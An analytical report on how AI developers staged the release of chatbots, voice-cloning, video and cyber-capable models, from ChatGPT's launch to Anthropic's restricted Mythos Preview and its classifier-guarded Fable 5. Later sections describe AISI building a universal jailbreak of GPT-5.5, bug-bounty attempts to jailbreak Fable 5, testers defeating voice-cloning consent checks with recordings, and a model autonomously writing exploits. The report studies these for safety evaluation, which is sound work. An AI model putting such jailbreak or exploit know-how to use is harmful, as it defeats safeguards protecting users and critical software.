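OpenAI (2022) said it wanted feedback on ChatGPT's strengths and weaknesses. It warned that the chatbot sometimes made things up or obeyed harmful instructions. OpenAI used a separate filter to warn users about some unsafe content or block it, and offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits for useful feedback.

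OpenAI released ChatGPT without a waitlist, and four of the people who made it explained why in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023). Similar models had been available through the API for almost a year, so Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, didn't regard ChatGPT as a completely new risk. Before launch, OpenAI's staff and outside groups tried to break it, and trusted users got early access. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, said the team's standard was that ChatGPT should be better than existing models on factual accuracy and other safety issues. The team's limited tests suggested that ChatGPT was a bit better, so they released it.

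That was at least a criterion, although OpenAI hadn't published it in advance. But it compares models without considering who will use them or how many people will. API customers were mostly developers, and OpenAI reviewed what they built, whereas anyone could use ChatGPT. If a chatbot gives harmful answers half as often as its predecessor but has a hundred times as many users, it gives fifty times as many harmful answers, assuming that people ask similar things. Schulman thought that ChatGPT differed from earlier models mainly in being easier to access and use.

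OpenAI badly underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT. Before the launch, some employees bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a report that Willison (2023) quotes. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. The same report says that many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January.

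Before ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI staff argued mostly about the product. They debated whether the chatbot was good enough and whether to wait for GPT-4, the company's next major model, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). An article excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* reports that some employees worried about rushing out something unfinished, while Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market.

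OpenAI did turn people away, but only because it ran out of computing capacity. Forbes' *The AI Era Begins Right Now* describes full servers, a two-hour outage, and OpenAI diverting some of the traffic to its training supercomputer while work on GPT-4 became a lower priority. By March 2023, Agarwal was calling ChatGPT a product, since developers could now build on it through an API.

### Google follows with Bard

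Google had been more cautious with LaMDA, a conversational model it announced in May 2021. Many people knew of it only because Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had concluded that it was sentient. In August 2022 Google started letting small groups of Americans try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen. The app offered three narrow demonstrations, and in one LaMDA would talk only about dogs.

ChatGPT made this pace hard to sustain. *Keeping AI in Check* (Simons, 2023) recounts that Google declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. On February 6, 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google announced Bard, a general chatbot built on LaMDA, and gave it to trusted testers. It opened a public waitlist in the US and Britain on March 21, then dropped the waitlist on May 10 and extended Bard to more than 180 countries and territories.

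Google kept the stages but went through them in about three months. Commercial pressure is a better supported explanation here than for DALL-E 2, because Google treated a rival's product as an emergency before it changed course. Bard also needed to be more reliable than a playful demonstration. Agarwal pointed out that a single factual error caused Google or Microsoft a lot of trouble, because people expected their chatbots to work as search engines.

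### Was the waitlist a safety measure?

A waitlist can make a model safer by limiting users to a number that reviewers can handle while the developer improves its filters. OpenAI's limit of 400 users for DALL-E 2 clearly did this, and OpenAI added new protections against fake faces before it invited a million people. The case that the waitlist made GPT-3 safer is weaker, because much of the safety came from product review, which continued after the waitlist ended.

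OpenAI published no criterion that GPT-3 or DALL-E 2 had to meet before its waitlist ended. It cited progress and confidence, which outsiders can't check. For DALL-E 2, it could, for example, have promised to open access once confirmed violations stayed below one image in 5,000 among 50,000 ordinary users. That test would have been imperfect, since it would have counted only the violations OpenAI caught, but everyone could have seen whether DALL-E 2 passed.

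When OpenAI opened GPT-3, it kept adult content off limits because its system couldn't reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. It said it intended to permit some uses once the system improved, which is the closest it came to publishing a condition for loosening a restriction. Outsiders could at least see what would have to change, although OpenAI gave no numerical threshold.

### The case for iterative deployment

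OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment. It releases a model, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that experience with weaker systems leaves developers with fewer situations where they have only one chance to get things right. Gradual release is also meant to give the public and governments time to adapt. The approach depends on AI improving in fairly small steps, so that lessons from one model apply to the next and mistakes are survivable.

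The record partly supports this. OpenAI learned from use that its length limit on GPT-3 was nearly pointless and that its early view of misuse was too narrow. ChatGPT's launch fits the argument about adaptation less well. The underlying technology had improved gradually and had been available for months, but most people hadn't noticed, so the public still experienced a sudden change. In its later post on safety and alignment, OpenAI called the launch a "Rorschach test" because people who expected AI to advance gradually saw a chance to learn, while those who expected a sudden jump saw a setback for safety.

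The approach also lacks a clear rule for when to stop. OpenAI has said that it would change its plans if the risks of deployment outweighed the benefits, and that it might then limit a model to trusted users, but it didn't say in either post how it would tell when that had happened. In 2025, Miles Brundage, the first-listed author of *Lessons learned*, objected that OpenAI was putting the burden of proof on those who wanted to hold a model back (Fortune, 2025).

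Developers can sometimes learn from a model's use without releasing it to the public. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, only OpenAI's staff had been using the long-task model that the company paused in 2026, but their use revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed.

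## Voice Engine and Sora: voice and video models held back over impersonation

Software can now copy a person's voice from a few seconds of recorded speech, and it can use a photo or short video to put someone's face in a scene that never happened. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have held back voice models because of the risk of impersonation, and OpenAI kept its video model Sora from the public for most of 2024.

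Impersonation is hard to control because the victim is usually not a user of the service. Someone whose voice a stranger has cloned never agreed to any terms, can't opt out by avoiding the product, and may not know that the clone exists. In a restricted release, developers usually check the customer's identity, but here they also have to find out whether the person being imitated consented.

The length of the sample determines how many people are at risk of impersonation. If a model needs an hour of clean speech, those at risk are mainly actors, politicians and podcasters, but if it needs only 15 seconds, anyone who has posted a video or recorded a voicemail greeting could be a target.

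### Voice Engine's partners and their conditions

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and announced it on March 29, 2024. The model uses text and a single 15-second audio sample to generate speech that closely resembles the speaker. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes private tests with a small group of partners that began in late 2023. HeyGen, a video company, used the model to translate videos while keeping the speakers' voices. Livox, which makes communication software for people with disabilities, gave nonverbal users voices that didn't sound robotic. Because the model needed only a short sample, doctors at Lifespan, a health system in Rhode Island, could restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumor using audio from a video she had made for a school project.

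The partners accepted several conditions:

- They could not impersonate anyone without consent or a legal right to do so.
- They had to get explicit, informed consent from the original speaker.
- They could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices.
- They had to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated.

OpenAI also watermarked the audio so it could trace clips back to Voice Engine, and monitored how partners used the model. With so few partners, it could rely on a contract to ensure that speakers had consented. It thought any broad release would need software to verify that speakers were knowingly adding their voices, and a "no-go" list to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

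By then, the public was already using Voice Engine. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) says the model had powered ChatGPT's voice mode since September 2023 and a text-to-speech service for developers since that November. Professional actors recorded the 15-second samples for the developer service's six voices. OpenAI was therefore restricting a capability more than a model. Anyone could have Voice Engine read text aloud, but only the partners could give it a voice to copy. OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-4o, a model that produces speech directly, by limiting it to preset voices. This is an unusually clear-cut way to restrict a capability, because a developer that doesn't accept voice samples from the public doesn't need a classifier to guess what a user intends.

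OpenAI said the tests with its partners would help it decide whether and how to release voice cloning widely, but it didn't say what result would count in favor of release. A commentator for GZERO Media argued that nobody needed a limited trial to understand the risks, since criminals were already phoning parents in their children's voices and someone had faked a robocall from President Biden. Partners such as a hospital and an education company were never going to impersonate anyone this way. A trial could still have tested whether a consent check works, but OpenAI's two posts from 2024 report no such test and give no figures on misuse.

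More than a year after the announcement, BGR found that Voice Engine was still limited to a short list of partners. In December 2025, OpenAI announced "broader access" to a product called Custom Voices, which it still limited to eligible customers (Salama, 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice*). Custom Voices does the same job as Voice Engine, though OpenAI didn't present it as Voice Engine under a new name.

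As of late 2026, customers still had to go through OpenAI's sales team to clone a voice from a recording. OpenAI's current instructions require two recordings. In one, the speaker must consent to the clone by reading a fixed sentence exactly, or the request fails. The other is a voice sample of up to 60 seconds, which the system rejects if the two voices don't match. Each organization can create at most 20 such voices. Any developer can instead create a voice without a recording, from a written description ("warm", "mid-range pitch"), but OpenAI forbids asking for a named person.

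After about two and a half years, OpenAI had moved from a few named partners to something like a tier for verified applicants and had added the consent software it called for in 2024, but it had not opened voice cloning to the public.

### Voicebox and VALL-E 2: papers without models

Meta withheld a voice model nine months before OpenAI's announcement. Meta AI's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) presented a model that could match the style of a two-second audio sample and speak six languages. Meta published a paper and audio samples but kept the model and code private, citing the risk of misuse. Less than four months earlier, it had sent LLaMA's weights to researchers.

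Meta also described a classifier that could distinguish real speech from Voicebox's output. It is useful if Voicebox leaks or someone rebuilds it from the paper, but it isn't much help to a person who gets a call made with another company's product.

Microsoft also withheld a voice model in June 2024. In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported the first system to reach "human parity" at imitating speakers it had not trained on, meaning that its speech scored better than the real recordings on robustness, naturalness and similarity to the speaker in tests on two standard datasets. A synthetic voice can beat a real recording on similarity because people don't sound exactly the same from one clip to the next. The researchers called VALL-E 2 purely a research project, with no plans for a product or public access, and warned that it could fool voice identification systems. They also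 wrote that any real-world version should include a way to confirm the speaker's approval.

Both companies withheld a model but published much of the method for building it. Chen and colleagues described the architecture and training method in detail, and noted that the only training data needed was ordinary speech with transcripts. A capable laboratory could learn a good deal from that, so the restriction mostly affected people who could use a finished tool but not build one. Most phone scammers are presumably in that group, but they could already get finished tools elsewhere.

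### What anyone could already buy

Voice cloning good enough to deceive someone over the phone was already available outside OpenAI when the company announced Voice Engine in March 2024. Two months earlier, a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice had told New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary election. In 2023, the startup Coqui had published XTTS, an open-weight model that can clone a voice from about six seconds of audio.

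In March 2025 the nonprofit Consumer Reports tested how well six companies' products prevented unauthorized voice cloning. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the six lacked basic protections. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required testers to confirm, by ticking a box or making a similar statement, that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript opened an account for anyone who gave a name and email address, according to Claburn in The Register.

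The other two products were harder to abuse, though one only slightly. Resemble AI required the speaker to record live, but the testers got around this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required the speaker to read a consent statement aloud. NBC Miami described this as the only safeguard of the six that was somewhat effective, because it is difficult to fake without first cloning the voice on another service.

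That exception matters for OpenAI's consent check too. Requiring the speaker to read a fixed sentence stops someone who has only a TikTok clip, but an attacker could use the clip to make a clone on a service that confirms consent only with a checkbox, then have the clone read the sentence. How well a careful company's safeguard works depends partly on the least careful company in the market. But an attacker who already has a convincing clone has little reason to use the careful company's service.

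According to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me*, one of the companies responded that it already screened customers and blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures. Such a list would help against fake robocalls that imitate a president, but not against calls that imitate a private person to deceive a relative.

More than a year later, the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, accused Speechify of still having almost no protection. Its *Draft Complaint* (2026), addressed to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), alleges that Speechify now shows users a script to read but never checks that they read it, and that users can upload a file instead. The group's testers cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone deliver the New Hampshire message. They also generated a call from a panicked grandchild who needed $5,000 for bail. Plans that included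 cloning started at $19 a month.

### How much fraud involves cloned voices

The best recent figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which counts complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. These figures are often misread because the headline number covers every kind of fraud in which the victim mentioned AI.

| AI-related complaints in 2025 | Number | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
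| All types | 22,364 | $893 million |
| Investment scams | 4,356 | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million |
| Confidence and romance scams | 626 | $19 million |
| "Distress" scams that imitate a loved one's voice | Not reported | Over $5 million |

Distress scams, the crime people usually associate with voice cloning, made up about 0.6 percent of the AI-related losses. The true share for cloned voices is higher, because criminals also use them to request wire transfers from businesses and to fake celebrity endorsements of investments, and the FBI doesn't report those cases separately. The FBI also notes that many victims don't realize AI was involved, so they may not report that a voice was cloned.

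Larger published figures measure other things. The FTC reported that people lost $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, but this includes text and email scams that didn't use AI. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America put AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's AI figure, and the group uses roughly the same ratio to allow for unreported scams in general, so its estimate probably isn't independent evidence.

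These figures don't show whether withholding Voice Engine, Voicebox or VALL-E 2 prevented any fraud. The FBI's report has no AI-related figures for earlier years, and nobody knows what the total would have been if OpenAI had offered voice cloning in ChatGPT.

### Setting a norm and warning the banks

A defender of these restrictions can reply that when a leading developer holds back a model, it sets a norm for others and gives institutions time to adapt, and that the restrictions were never meant to stop every clone. OpenAI's list of steps it wanted to encourage began with phasing out voice authentication, in which a bank recognizes customers by their voices. The company had also been demonstrating its voice-cloning technology to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023.

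The evidence for a norm is mixed. Three large developers held back, although Meta went first and so wasn't following OpenAI. A weaker norm of recorded consent has also spread somewhat. Microsoft sells a voice-cloning service that requires the speaker to record a consent statement naming the company that will use the voice. But a year after OpenAI's announcement, most of the companies in the Consumer Reports test still relied on the customer's word. By 2026 xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI, was inviting developers to create up to 30 custom voices for free.

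OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later gave some evidence that the warning to banks wasn't enough. In July 2025, 16 months after the announcement, he told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authorization to move large sums, and that this terrified him.

I find it hard to accept that withholding Voice Engine gave banks more time, because by March 2024 attackers could already get good enough voice clones elsewhere. If anything helped the banks, it was OpenAI's warning, which it could have given while releasing the model, though a company is more convincing when it calls its product dangerous and also refuses to sell it.

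A better defense of the restriction is that it kept voice cloning from becoming more convenient. ChatGPT already had an enormous audience in 2024, and most of its users would never have looked for a specialist cloning service. BGR's writer worried about malicious actors, but also about ordinary people who might clone a friend's voice for fun. Keeping cloning out of ChatGPT probably prevented some of that casual misuse, even if it made no difference to a determined scammer.

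### Sora: from selected artists to an app

OpenAI previewed Sora, which makes video from written descriptions, in February 2024. At first it gave access only to safety testers and, for feedback on the product, to a group of artists, designers and filmmakers. That November, several of the artists posted a tool online that let anyone generate videos through their access, with an open letter complaining that OpenAI was using artists as unpaid testers and for publicity. OpenAI suspended the early-access program within hours. It could end this leak because only a login was exposed, whereas the LLaMA leak exposed the model's weights.

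OpenAI released Sora to ChatGPT subscribers in many countries in December 2024. At first it let only a small share of users upload images of people, and said it would extend the feature as its protections against deepfakes improved. As it had with faces in DALL-E 2, OpenAI released the model but restricted the riskiest input.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced Sora's successor on September 30, with synchronized speech and a new social app. The app was initially invitation-only and limited to the United States and Canada. Users could consent to the use of their likeness by recording themselves to create a "cameo". They could decide who could put it in videos and withdraw it later. This resembles the consent check OpenAI had proposed for voices.

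The rule didn't protect dead people, who can't record a cameo, and OpenAI allowed videos of historical figures. Users soon made crude videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In October OpenAI blocked his likeness at his estate's request and said that representatives of other recently deceased figures could ask for the same. The rule didn't always protect living people either. The actor Bryan Cranston's voice and face appeared in Sora videos although he had not opted in, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after he and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA complained.

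All this happened within weeks of the launch, while people still needed an invitation. The invitations limited how many people joined but didn't screen them for impersonation risk, and the app still passed a million downloads in less than five days. A few hundred testers told to embarrass the company might have found both problems with less harm.

OpenAI eventually withdrew Sora for a different reason. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company decided in March 2026 to shut Sora down because it used too much computing power. Sora became unavailable on April 26. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company was planning to bring it back, and described the closure as part of wider cuts to side projects that needed a lot of servers. Google and xAI had continued with video generation in the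 meantime.

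## Claude Mythos Preview: a model limited to defenders of critical software

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. At the time, no public model was known to match it at attacking computer systems, whereas other companies already sold voice cloning when OpenAI and Microsoft held theirs back. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had a comparable tool. On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with new safeguards.

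### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program's owner never allowed. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compared it with Mythos Preview on flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway on 29 more.

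That test was easier than attacking a real browser. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mozilla had already patched the flaws, and the test left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that confines malicious code. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still outperformed the earlier models when Anthropic removed those two. It could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably.

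Mythos Preview also found and exploited previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in every major operating system and web browser. To find them, Carlini and colleagues put the model in an isolated environment with a program and its source code, asked it in a short prompt to find a vulnerability, and let it experiment. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search that found it took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

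The most worrying result for a public release came from Anthropic engineers with no formal security training. They asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a program remotely, went to bed, and had a complete working exploit in the morning. Releasing it publicly would give a new ability to do harm to far more people than releasing a model that only made experts faster.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got similar results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of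 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

AISI tested the model on a network with no active defenders and did not penalize it for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, and left open whether it could break into well-defended ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and also judged the model a major advance in developing exploits.

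### Why Anthropic withheld it

Anthropic's own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction, as a footnote in the system card states. The card rates the catastrophic risks that the policy covers as low. Anthropic withheld the model largely because of its hacking skills. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned about the model's ability to build exploits and combine them into complete attacks.

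Carlini and colleagues expected models like this to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compared them to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. The danger was the transition, when attackers could exploit new flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Giving defenders the model first was supposed to help them through this period.

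Anthropic planned to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block dangerous output. It would first try the safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. The plan was more specific than any OpenAI had given for GPT-3 or DALL-E 2, because it identified what was needed before wide release. But Anthropic did not specify how robust the safeguards had to be, and no policy did either, because the restriction was voluntary.

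Before Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely available inside the company on February 24, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems. This was the company's first such review. The public learned of the model in March through a data leak, which Fortune reported.

### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco, Apple and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity and reached it through Anthropic's servers or those of three cloud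 companies, so none received the weights.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for about 5,000 searches on the scale of the OpenBSD one. Usage beyond the credits cost $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens, five times Opus 4.8's later price. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company chose organizations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the announcement didn't list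 those requirements.

Anthropic used classifiers to monitor its partners for three kinds of request: prohibited ones, such as writing a computer worm; high-risk ones with some legitimate uses, such as developing exploits; and lower-risk ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities. It blocked none of these, because blocking exploit development would have obstructed the work the partners were given access to do. Safety therefore depended on each partner being honest and keeping outsiders away from the model.

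From launch day, an unauthorized group used Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment. Vetting a company doesn't cover everyone with access to its contractors' systems. Monitoring without blocking is also a poor defense against an intruder, because even if a classifier flags a request for an exploit, the model may still answer it.

### Ten thousand flaws, far fewer patches

Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May 22, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

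Anthropic wrote that progress now depended less on finding flaws than on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. Mozilla could fix its browser with its own staff, but much of the internet runs on open-source software that volunteers maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself, and some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches. High- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

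Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source work. Some of the May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post in which Coopersmith (2026) copied Anthropic's figures to a security mailing list. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026) and include flaws that other Claude models found.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
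|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By May 22, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws, or 14 percent. Nobody has published how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed in their own software.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Maintainers normally have 90 days before the details of a flaw become public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably undercounting the patches. The people doing the work were also overloaded.

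The November figures suggest that overload was the biggest problem. Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws without a known patch grew from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, only about 40 percent of those flaws had been patched more than five months later. The true share is somewhat uncertain because Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

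A patch also protects only the people who install it. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the public identifier of a known flaw and the code change that fixed it, and the model built a working exploit without further help. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. An attacker with a similar model can therefore use a published fix to work out how to attack, which puts anyone slow to update in more danger than before.

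### How serious were the flaws?

Mythos Preview usually rated the severity of its own findings. In April, Anthropic's outside reviewers agreed exactly with 89 percent of its ratings in a sample of 198. By May 22, reviewers had examined a larger set of 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical. Of these, they confirmed 91 percent as real flaws but only 62 percent as high or critical.

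Maintainers were more skeptical still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares their ratings with Claude's on the same findings. Claude put 91.5 percent of the findings in the top two categories, and the maintainers put 51.3 percent there. A maintainer may know that attackers can't reach a piece of code in normal use, which is hard to tell from the code alone. If the partners' 10,000 flaws also rested on the model's ratings, and those ratings were confirmed as often as in the larger check, the total would be closer to 6,000 serious flaws, which is still a lot.

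Garrity, whose employer sells information about vulnerabilities, also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger marked 202 as fixed. The ledger also had more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, which made Garrity doubt Anthropic's claim that over 91 percent of reviewed findings were real. This second criticism is weaker because Anthropic counts duplicates as real flaws. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when someone edits the details and creates a new one, so a withdrawn finding wasn't necessarily a false alarm.

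The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic had a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret. It published cryptographic fingerprints of the findings it had reported or planned to report, so that outsiders can later confirm that it had a given report on a given date and hasn't changed the details. Most of the possible flaws its models had found were not yet included, and the fingerprints don't help anyone judge in the meantime whether the thousands of undisclosed findings are any good.

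### The defenders left outside

Glasswing gave some defenders a much better tool than others had, and countries, banks and open-source maintainers outside the program complained. All 11 named launch partners were based in the United States, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among them. Foreign governments and smaller banks would benefit when Microsoft or Cisco fixed its products, but they couldn't use Mythos Preview to search the software they had written themselves.

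Anthropic largely agreed that the group was too small. It wrote on June 2 that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 had them. Anthropic promised to expand access further in the United States and abroad, giving priority to essential infrastructure, critical open-source projects and safety testers.

Anthropic told everyone else that they could start with weaker models. Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere Anthropic looked, even though it was bad at exploiting them, and companies used Opus 4.7 through Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic also offered some security teams the tools that it and its partners had built around Mythos Preview. Starting with weaker models was reasonable advice for organizations that hadn't yet scanned their code with any model,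 but less useful to those that had and were worried about flaws that only Mythos Preview could find.

Many open-source maintainers were already receiving more reports than they could handle. Garrity writes that of five Mythos findings in curl, a widely used data-transfer program led by Daniel Stenberg, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. Access to the model might have let maintainers like Stenberg check and fix their own code, but someone would still have had to verify the findings.

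Anthropic's initial spending didn't match this need. It set aside 25 times as much in credits for running the model as in donations to open-source security groups, although the credits presumably cost it less than their face value. By late May it had also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project, to help maintainers sort through reports. Paying more people to write patches at the start might have improved security more than finding another thousand flaws.

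### A public model catches up within 23 days

On April 30, 23 days after the Mythos announcement, AISI published its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use through ChatGPT. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of the expert-level puzzles and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also finished the 32-step network attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, but 10 attempts each are too few to show that either model was better.

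AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. In the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the results were:

| Simulated attack | Mythos Preview, first version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company network) | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Not solved | 3 of 10 | Not solved |

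The GPT-5.5 figure for The Last Ones is AISI's updated figure. The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to solve Cooling Tower, so Anthropic had probably regained a lead. The improvement also means test results for one version can quickly become outdated, even when the model's name stays the same.

GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse, but in six hours AISI developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. At least for a time, a skilled attacker who couldn't get Mythos Preview could have used a public model of similar ability.

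The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have skipped the restriction, or that a shortage of computing power was the real reason for it. GPT-5.5 did make the restriction less useful. But on April 7 Anthropic couldn't have known AISI's results, and the fact that OpenAI released a comparable model doesn't show that doing so was safe.

The defenders' head start was therefore much shorter than the 168 days that *The Oracle's Gambit* recommended, at least for the skills AISI measured. It may have lasted longer for finding and exploiting unknown flaws in heavily tested software, where Anthropic reported in late May that Mythos Preview still led two new academic benchmarks. Glasswing's partners could also keep using the model after the head start ended. The first close competitor had arrived in about three weeks, and on June 2 Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of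 this class within 6 to 12 months.

Defenders are unlikely to get a long head start while models improve this fast. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend. Open-source maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a single flaw.

### Fable 5: the same model with classifiers

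On June 2 Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards. It said that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop" them. Seven days later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said the model's safeguards were robust enough. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards removed.

The difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a set of classifiers, which hand flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and let the user know. Anthropic lists three areas that the classifiers cover:

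- In cybersecurity, they cover exploits and other parts of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it.
- In biology and chemistry, they cover most requests, because Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough.
- They also look for distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing one, as the Stanford group did when it made Alpaca.

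*Behold Mythos!* adds requests about building cutting-edge AI to the list.

Anthropic based its confidence on several tests. In cybersecurity tests where nobody tried to evade the classifiers, Fable 5 made no progress. Testers in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. However, AISI made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period.

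Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 slow and expensive enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. It didn't claim that the model was impossible to jailbreak. Anthropic also began storing all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to help it spot attacks spread over many requests. Safety-case researchers had outlined this kind of safeguards argument, in which a developer has to resist attacks and also respond to them quickly.

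The tests support the first half of that argument better than the second. Testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a much better result than for GPT-5.5, where AISI found one in six hours, though different people ran the tests under different conditions. But members of the public can together spend 1,000 hours attacking a popular model on its first afternoon. Anthropic gave no figure in its announcement for how quickly it could detect or fix a successful jailbreak, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it would respond in time.

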